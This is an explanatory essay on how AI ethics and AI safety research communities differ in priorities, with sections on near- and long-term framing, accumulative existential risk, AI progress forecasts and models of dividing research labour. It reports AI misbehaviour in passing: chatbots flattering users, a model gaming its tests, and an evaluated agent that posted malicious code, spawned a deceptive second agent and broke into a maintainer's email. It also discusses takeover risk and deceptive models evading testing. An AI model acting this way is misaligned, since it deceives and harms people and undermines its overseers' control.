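# How Research Groups with Different Priorities Coexist in AI Safety

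## The research groups and how they came to differ

AI safety research, in the broad sense, aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about which harms should come first. Some prioritize harms that existing systems cause now, such as discrimination in health care or the loss of privacy. Others prioritize harms that much more capable systems might cause, including human extinction. A community has formed around each concern. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems already in use. The AI safety community, despite its name, covers only part of AI safety research in the broad sense. Its members, most of them technical researchers, worry mainly that people will misuse highly capable AI or lose control of it.

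The two communities seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined researchers in the same community. Even so, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, treat the picture of two opposed camps as a caricature. Researchers can also be grouped by the kind of work they do, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) did in *Studying People to Study AI*, a survey of 93 researchers. They counted 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study a system together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance researchers and 10 who work on moral and philosophical questions. Most respondents came through a single conference that attracts both communities, so these proportions may not reflect the whole field.

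### What the researchers do

An AI ethics researcher often starts from a system that already makes decisions about people. A bias auditor runs the system on data about different groups and compares the errors. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite some well-known results: face-analysis software that was less accurate for some groups than for others, a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients, and covert racism in language models' responses to dialect. Privacy researchers test whether users can extract personal details from a model's training data. People who work on accountability may study statutes and company charts to find out who should answer for a harm. Others try to explain to people rejected by an algorithm what would have changed the decision, so that they can contest it.

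Robustness researchers mostly try to make systems fail. They write down a threat model, a description of an imagined attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and then attack within those limits. In red-teaming, the attacker plays a malicious user of the finished product. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities build tests of what a model could do for such a user or on its own. For example, they test whether it can give instructions for making a dangerous chemical or pursue a goal over many steps without supervision.

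A model that behaves well in a test may not behave well outside it, and a deceptive model would be hard to catch by testing, so interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings. Older methods showed which parts of an input most influenced the output, such as the region of a photograph that determined its label. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a more ambitious aim. They trace the model's intermediate computations and try to give a causal account of how it reached its answer.

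Developers train language models partly by having people judge the answers, which stops working once nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety*, describe "scalable oversight" as the search for ways to supervise systems that have become much more capable than their designers. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against challenges from another system, usually a copy of itself, and a human who could not have checked the answer alone decides which system won. To test such a method today, researchers pick a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor applies the method, and the expert marks the result.

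Some research does not require an existing AI system. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, try to establish what is true of anything that pursues goals. In related philosophical work, researchers ask whether an intelligent agent would have reason to gather resources and power whatever its final goal, since these help with almost any goal.

Governance researchers in both the ethics and safety communities study and propose rules, such as audits, or licences for models that take more than a set amount of computing power to train. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep developers accountable, while safety researchers care more about technical reliability over a system's whole life. Both communities also study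 interpretability. Ethics researchers may examine whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it, while safety researchers are more likely to examine whether it helps an engineer monitor the system. Because the topics overlap, they don't show which community a researcher belongs to, and the communities' different histories explain more.

### Two histories

The AI safety community grew out of philosophical writing about machines smarter than people. Roytburg and Miller name Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its founding figures. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so research on how to steer it must come before it is built. Yudkowsky concluded that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape human control and cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research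 Institute in Berkeley was an early home for such thinking. Kaste reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the American broadcaster NPR first visited the institute in 2011, when it had another name.

Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, gave the cause much of its direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over a decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged elite institutions to take extinction seriously. In 2016, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out a technical agenda that turned several of the philosophers' worries into problems for machine-learning engineers. The community kept some of its earlier habits. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions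 for an ethnography, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to describe close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation. Such a group can move fast, but its members can also end up thinking alike.

AI ethics grew out of the older academic fields of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. It gained momentum in the 2010s, when researchers could point to harm from products already on the market. Since 2018 it has had two conferences of its own, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). By July 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could collect 833 papers from AIES and 942 from FAccT. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. AI safety researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and often release their latest work as preprints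 and blog posts.

Because of these backgrounds, the communities tend to suspect different causes when a system goes wrong, and both could be right about the same system. Suppose a hospital's algorithm refers too few Black patients for treatment. A researcher from the safety tradition will tend to look for a mistake in the objective the designers gave it. One from the ethics tradition will tend to look at the unequal care recorded in the data, and to ask who chose the objective and whom it serves.

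Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. They found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300 papers), overtaking ethics. These figures depend heavily on how safety is defined, and Silva and Oduro call their definitions their main design decision. They limited safety to work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They put discrimination under ethics and the robustness of ordinary models in a separate category.

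### The broad and the narrow sense of "AI safety"

*Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, describes how the term "AI safety" came to have two meanings. People who worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. The essay presents this as a bid for legitimacy, since the term grouped their concern with less extreme problems, such as how to keep self-driving cars from crashing. The term became broad enough that a fellow director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Others had popularised that second label because "AI safety" had become too diluted. According to the essay, "AI safety" is now shorthand for preventing extinction again, though it still covers other concerns. This is one participant's memory, and motives are hard to check after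 ten years.

Some recent usage is narrow in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 100 participants, covers technical research on general-purpose AI. It leaves out policy research and systems built for a single purpose (its example is self-driving cars).

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed literature, supports the broad sense. It finds research on a wide range of risks, over the whole life of AI systems, and disputes the idea that the field is mainly about extinction. But the sample favours that result. If members of the AI safety community put much of their newest work on forums and in preprints, a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers will miss much of it. The review recommends that later studies include those sources.

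The choice between the two senses has practical consequences. Silva and Oduro point to the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies state which risks would make them halt or restrict a model. These frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, contain no trigger for racial discrimination. In Silva and Oduro's view, the scope of safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They also report that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in their collection mention race. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already assigned papers about discrimination to ethics, but their point about company frameworks does not depend on it.

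### Does ethics work belong to AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, which counts a project as AI safety research if and only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. Many researchers would agree if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers and organisations often act on some other definition, and they describe two habits that conflict with the Safety Conception.

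Some people use "AI safety" only for catastrophic harm from future systems, which pushes bias, privacy and misinformation to the margin. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and reduces hazards in things like aircraft and chemical plants. This second usage also excludes theoretical work on power-seeking agents, even though that work is among the most central topics in the AI safety community.

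Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety would be best. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the standard research programmes belong together and whether using it would help reduce harm.

They have a strong case on explanation. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models and has no special tie to catastrophe. Their best example is that a language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason, which is that both were in its training data. A boundary between ethics and safety would separate two results of the same mechanism. They also imagine two papers that report similar experiments, only one of which presents them as a step towards safe future systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that paper counts as AI safety, though the difference lies in the framing. People who already share the community's outlook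 will supply that framing, and others will be excluded.

They have more trouble with the second test, which compares a community that chooses projects solely by how much harm they would prevent with communities that first restrict themselves to catastrophes or to engineering. The unrestricted community does better by definition. But nobody knows how much harm a given project will prevent, and disagreement about this is what divides researchers. Researchers could all adopt the broad definition and still disagree. The comparison also considers each community in isolation. If the AI safety community worked only on catastrophes while another group dealt competently with present harms, it is not obvious that anything would be lost, as long as funders and governments listened to both.

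Harding and Kirk-Giannini do consider the worry that their definition would draw effort away from catastrophic risk. They reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, it will win on its merits. (They suspect that it does not.)

If their view prevailed, researchers on social and on catastrophic harms would publish in the same venues, AI companies would stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders would consider projects that don't mention extinction. Some ethics work would still fall outside the broad definition because it does not necessarily aim to reduce harm. For example, a scholar might ask whether a government may legitimately hand a decision to a machine, or seek justice for people whom a system has already hurt. Ethics researchers who regard power and justice as central to their subject may not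 feel that the definition includes them.

### Who the public sees

Few people outside research follow any of this. The politicians, company heads and campaigners they see in the news form alliances that don't match the divide between ethics and safety researchers. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue to unite Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, notes that Bannon also ended up on the same side of an AI bill as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. (Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder in this area.) Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a rift on the American right between technology libertarians such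 as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen and populists such as Bannon and Tucker Carlson.

Companies add to the confusion. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses firms like Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that they talk of doom to shape the rules for their own industry. Some may do this, but a company's motives don't settle whether a particular experiment on a particular model was sound. Still, researchers and companies are hard to separate. The donors' money helped train people who now work in AI companies, universities and government, and Kasirzadeh, who has done much to map the divide, has posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

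According to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

The researchers' own disagreement is therefore easy to miss, or to mistake for one between other groups. *Alignment and safety part one* jokes about the historians who will one day have to sort it out. In its telling, ethics people mistake safety people for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists, and both groups hate them for it. The disagreement also raises practical questions. Can researchers divide the work between present and future harms without hurting progress on either? When does a field learn more from several approaches than from one? And why does a disagreement about priorities turn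 hostile among people who all want to prevent harm?

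## What "near-term" and "long-term" separate

People usually describe the disagreement over priorities as one between near-term and long-term concerns. The terms suggest a disagreement about dates, and the researcher Seth Baum accordingly called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared published definitions of the terms and found that they cover much more than dates. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or mainly, once AI is much more advanced. His definition uses a date for near-term issues but a level of capability for long-term ones, so an issue can be both. If much more advanced systems arrived next year, society would soon be grappling with the long-term issues they raised.

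### Four dimensions, and a fifth

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four choices that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine. Researchers can study today's systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), immediate effects or effects far in the future (impacts), only well-understood problems or also speculative ones (certainty), and harms of every size or only very large ones (extremity). All four are matters of degree.

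How advanced an AI system is and how long its effects last match less often than the labels "near-term" and "long-term" imply. Today's systems could have effects that last for generations, for instance if companies' use of personal data changes what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed research groups on a chart with capabilities and impacts as its axes. They put the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI studied mostly long-term effects, but of systems ranging from current to very advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone put their own work where fairly ordinary systems have lasting effects, an area they thought other researchers had neglected, perhaps because it fits neither label.

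Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a problem. These motives conflict because nobody has observed AI cause harm on the scale of extinction, so anyone who insists on well-understood problems has to leave out the largest ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this conflict is a central cause of the divide between the communities. That is plausible, but their evidence is statements from a few prominent people and organisations rather than a survey of researchers.

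One of their examples shows how people can argue about dates when they disagree about something else. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed that it would come soon. Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already, which a better survey would not have settled.

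All four dimensions describe the harm. It is worth adding a fifth that describes the research, the time it takes to produce something usable, which may be a month or thirty years. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, once compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng said that nobody had set foot on the planet and asked how anyone could worry about it productively. This combines two claims, that the danger is far off and that research on it cannot yet produce anything useful, and a person can accept one and reject the other. Research that takes 25 years, on a harm due in 2050, needed to start by 2025, while research that takes one year, on a harm due in 2035, could wait until 2034.

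### Four awkward cases

The table places four examples on the five dimensions: a hiring system that marks down qualified women, a chatbot that flatters its users, a model that games its tests, and the mathematical theory of agents. By convention, people would probably call the first two near-term and the last two long-term. The table's placements are rough, and researchers would dispute some of them.

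| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Time to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring system | Current | Immediate, perhaps lasting decades | High | Serious for the people rejected | Weeks or months for an audit |
| Flattering chatbot | Current, perhaps also advanced | Immediate and later | High for today's harm, lower for later harm | Usually mild now, possibly severe later | Months or years |
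| Model that games its tests | Current, as a guide to advanced | Mostly later | High for the behaviour, low for where it leads | Possibly extreme | Months or years |
| Theory of agents | Mostly advanced | Later | High for the theorems, low for their relevance | Possibly extreme | Possibly decades |

The two-way label copes with the hiring system and the theory of agents, more or less. It misplaces the other two.

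An auditor can measure the hiring system's errors in a few weeks, and the employer can then repair or drop it. Its effects may last longer, because a rejected applicant gains no experience and the next employer's software may score her lower for the gap. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether such injustices could have irreversible consequences for inequality. The answer depends partly on what "long-term" means. A sociologist might use it for a disadvantage that the applicant passes on to her children. A researcher who worries about extinction means centuries or more, and would want to know how a hiring tool's effects could last that long, which Prunkl and Whittlestone don't explain.

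Flattery by chatbots is harder to classify as a near-term or long-term problem. A chatbot may earn a good rating in training by praising a bad business plan, and that habit harms users today. Geoffrey Hinton described the same fault in general terms at a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, saying that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The fault might lead a much more capable system to hide a mistake from its supervisors. Reducing flattery in a current model may therefore be both near-term and long-term work, if the remedy still works on later models.

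The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are hardest to apply to the model that games its tests. At the same event, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human ratings, described what an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude had done in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email. An existing model did all this in 2026, so the case is near-term by date and by capability. Safety researchers care about it mainly because of what a more capable system might do with the same habit, but an ethics researcher could just as well ask who is responsible for the break-in.

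"Long-term" describes the theory of agents well on most dimensions. Certainty is the exception, since a theorem is as certain as anything in AI research, though it is unclear whether real systems resemble the agents in the theorem.

The labels are still usable if both refer to how capable the systems are. Near-term work is research on harms that existing systems cause or soon could, and long-term work is research on harms expected from much more capable systems, whenever those arrive. Test-gaming belongs to both, which seems right.

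### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two agendas more directly. The paper uses the usual definition of an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Most writing on the subject has described what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which a single sudden event does the damage. The standard example is a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips, which kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until it can no longer recover from a shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

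Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has worn away trust, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse and riots follow. People who have learned to distrust every source can't agree on what is happening, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

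The two kinds of risk call for different rules. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe through central control of advanced AI, modelled on the treaties that limit nuclear weapons. Accumulative risk calls for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for trouble that could spread from bank to bank.

If the theory is right, the two communities have something to study together. Disinformation researchers and extinction researchers would both want to know how much false content a society can absorb before it stops functioning. Even safety researchers who doubt the gradual route have a reason to care, because a country that can't agree on basic facts would respond badly to a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh adds that researchers on one agenda can adopt methods from the other, as they already have with interpretability.

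This theory brings in only part of the ethics agenda, since Kasirzadeh concedes that not all social risks have existential implications. The story includes discriminatory profiling, but without it the grids would still fail and the markets would still crash. Much of the damage comes from cyberattacks, which the AI safety community already studies as misuse. To join the shared agenda, someone who audits hiring software would have to show that biased hiring leaves a society noticeably less able to survive a blackout. Most auditors would say the injustice to the applicant is reason enough for their work, and the theory gives them a different and possibly worse reason.

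The evidence that ordinary harms can add up to an existential catastrophe is also thin. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic is evidence that a local shock can quickly become global, but not that the world can't recover. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build monitoring systems and run simulations. But Kasirzadeh sets no thresholds at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous, and admits that the probabilities are harder to model than those of a single event, so a funder who accepted the whole argument would still not know how to divide a budget.

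The theory therefore only partly connects the near-term and long-term agendas. It works best for disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, where harms can plausibly spread and make each other worse. It has so far added little to the analysis of discrimination against individuals beyond a new term.

### When the long term may be three years away

Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe would happen. Recent progress has made it harder to avoid asking when. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons at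 50% reliability are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. METR's older estimate was seven months, or a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about an earlier update, already put the pace at tenfold and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November 2026 figure is no slower.

In Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He then defined a takeover, in remarks quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), as AI systems pursuing goals and calling the shots, when a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's figure for 2027. If this is right, long-term work concerns a danger that could arrive before a student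 who starts a doctorate today finishes it.

Most forecasters expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May, of when a commercially available system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, was 2047.

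These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A system could escape control without being commercially available or outperforming both the best accountants and the best novelists. A high risk within three years is also compatible with a median forecast decades away, because a median only loosely limits the probability of much earlier dates. Someone could expect the panel's milestone in 2050 and still see a 10% chance of disaster before 2030.

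Even experts still disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between individuals accounted for roughly half the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts. The recent record favours those who expected fast progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues also reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI seems to have solved one as early as September 2026, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress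 the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

Sceptics answer that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the delay could become very long.

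Other evidence also suggests that progress is uneven. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the measure and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier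 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The pace on checkable software tasks is therefore fairly well established, but how far it carries over to other work is still uncertain.

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that readers might draw from the assessment: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second, because a shortage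 of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

An early date would undermine one common argument for putting near-term work first, that there is time to solve today's problems before anything more advanced arrives. It would also divide the people who do long-term work. A 15-year programme in the theory of agents that began now would finish in 2041. On the panel's forecast, that is too late in slightly more than a quarter of the cases in which the milestone arrives this century. It would also be too late for Christiano's three years, so anyone who shares that fear has reason to move from theory to work on test-gaming. An early date would not change the argument for auditing a hiring system, unless the audit competes with other work for the same people and money.

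### Dates, evidence and values

Christiano and the median panellist disagree partly about dates, as do Naam and the people who extrapolate METR's trend. Forecasts recorded in advance, measurements of real work, and outside access to what companies now withhold all help to resolve these disputes. Time will settle them anyway, but if the early dates are right, the answer may come too late to use. Researchers could agree beforehand on which results would change their plans. For example, a sceptic might name the internal time horizon at OpenAI that would justify a move into long-term work.

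Two researchers who both expect the panel's milestone in 2050 can still disagree about whether today's research could help, which Ng doubted, or whether social harms accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes. These disagreements are about evidence, and research can reduce them. For example, someone could test whether a remedy for flattery in a small model still works in a larger one, or check whether older theoretical work ever proved useful to engineers.

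Forecasts and experiments cannot settle disagreements about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two: whether people have a special obligation to those alive today over those who will live later, and whether the worst-off should come first. Researchers can state their position openly, as Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, and funders can support work based on more than one position.

Differences in values explain less of the division than they may seem to, though. A researcher who puts the worst-off first may still work on extinction risk if the worst-off seem likely to suffer most in the events leading up to it. And if Christiano is right, the people in danger are already alive, so even someone who felt no obligation to future generations would have reason to worry. The dispute about future people matters most if AI develops slowly. If it develops quickly, researchers would still have to decide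 how to weigh a chance of catastrophe against certain injury to people who have already been treated badly.

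## When dividing the work beats agreeing on priorities

People who disagree about priorities can divide the work without first settling the disagreement, and sometimes this serves a field better than agreement would. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made the case with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But this molecule's structure can be found only by building models, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". Although each chemist chose sensibly, the group failed because nobody tried the other method.

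Kitcher, a philosopher of science, also had real cases in mind. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have proved that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Du Toit may have been unreasonable given the evidence at the time, but geology was better off with a few people like him than with none.

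### Sixty researchers and two methods

For example, suppose 60 researchers share one problem and can choose between two methods. A method used by n people succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) if it is the better one and 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)) if it is the weaker one. The 0.6 and 0.3 are ceilings that adding people cannot raise, and each additional person helps less than the last. The first 20 people take a method to 63% of its ceiling, the next 20 to 86%, and another 20 only to 95%.

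If all 60 people use the better method, they have a 57% chance of solving the problem. The sixtieth person adds only about 0.15 percentage points. That person working alone on the weaker method would give it a 1.5% chance of success, so moving people to the weaker method improves the overall chance until one more move would no longer help. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 42 people on the better method and 18 on the weaker one, which raises the chance of solving the problem to 61%.

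| Researchers on the better and the weaker method | Chance of success if the methods are independent | Chance of success if only one method can work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 56 and 4 | 0.587 | 0.618 |
| 48 and 12 | 0.607 | 0.681 |
| 42 and 18 | 0.611 | 0.705 |
| 37 and 23 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.591 | 0.699 |

Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both work. The last column shows this case. The best split is then 37 to 23, and the gain over unanimity is 14 percentage points instead of four. A second method is most valuable when it works exactly where the first one doesn't, and much less valuable when both fail for the same reason. For example, two ways of supervising a model that rely on its written reasoning would both fail if the model stopped writing its reasoning down.

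The table also shows that any division between 48 to 12 and an even split achieves at least half of the available gain, so a field can do fairly well without knowing the true probabilities.

In Kitcher's formula, the better method should have a fixed number more people than the other, whatever the community's size. In this example, that number is about 14. A community of 14 or fewer should therefore all work on the better method, while a community of 600 should split almost evenly, 307 to 293. Putting everyone on one method is easier to justify in a small field than in a large one, and it becomes harder to justify in AI safety research as more people and AI agents join.

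Kitcher treats rival theories separately, because people who work on a false theory may waste all their effort. Suppose one theory has a 55% chance of being true and its rival 45%. Kitcher assigns a value of 1 if the whole community backs the true theory and −1 if it backs the false one, so backing the likelier theory is worth 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10, on average. If the community divides, it can reach a settled answer later. Suppose that answer is worth 0.6 because it comes late, and a true theory has an even chance of overcoming its current problems in time. Dividing is then worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, on average. But if the chances are 80% and 20%, backing the likelier theory is worth 0.60, and the community should do that.

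Kitcher notes that dividing the work also loses its appeal when immediate action is very valuable. Someone who shares Christiano's fear of a takeover within three years could therefore accept everything in Kitcher's argument and still think there is no time to develop the less promising idea.

### Credit as a guide

AI safety researchers mostly choose their own methods, though funders and employers have some influence. Kitcher's high-minded chemists show how badly this can turn out. Kitcher compares them with a neighbouring community of egoists who only want a prize. If a method succeeds, everybody who worked on it has the same chance of winning. An egoist therefore judges a method by its chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

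When all 60 researchers use the better method, each has a 0.95% chance of winning the prize. Anyone who switches to the weaker method has a 1.46% chance, so people start to switch. They stop when 48 use the better method and 12 use the weaker one, because each person's chance is then about 1.1% with either method and nobody gains by moving. This division gives the community a 60.7% chance of success, almost the highest possible, even though the researchers care only about their own chances.

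In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses a similar idea to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and none to a rival who was a week away from the same result. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of spreading people over research programmes, and argues that this one does so especially efficiently.

However, the figure of 48 to 12 does not account for the possibility that both methods succeed and two groups have a claim to one prize. If each group is then equally likely to have finished first, the few people on the weaker method lose the most, because the bigger group will often have succeeded too. With the same numbers, only four people would stay on the weaker method, and the community's chance of success would fall to 0.587. That is still better than unanimity, but most of the gain from dividing the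 work is gone.

Self-interest divides the work even less well when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose that each method needs 20 people to reach its ceiling and that the first few achieve very little. With 40 people on the better method and 20 on the weaker one, both reach their ceilings, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.72, compared with 0.60 if all 60 people work on the better method. But under Kitcher's formula for such cases, the first person to switch to the weaker method would cut their own chance of the prize from 1% to about 0.2%, so nobody switches.

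Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can get a whole group to switch methods at once. If seven people switch together, each has a 1.2% chance of the prize. Others then improve their own chances by joining them one at a time, until the split reaches 40 to 20. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can make science more flexible. A funder could achieve the same thing less coercively by paying for seven people to switch together, though seven individual grants might not work if each recipient were free to choose a method.

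### Explorers, followers and a programming error

Kitcher's race ends when somebody finds the structure, since finding it again is of little use. Most research isn't like this. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) gives the example of chemists who made artificial components of DNA. Each result opened up more work, as a second group built these components into a strand and a third studied their electronic properties.

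Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a landscape of research approaches. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid represents an approach, which combines a question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The landscape has two hills, and the scientists start on flat ground, unable to see either. "Controls" search on their own, "followers" prefer squares that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those squares. Communities of followers did worse than communities of controls, and mavericks did far better than both. Adding a few mavericks also made followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture for many fields.

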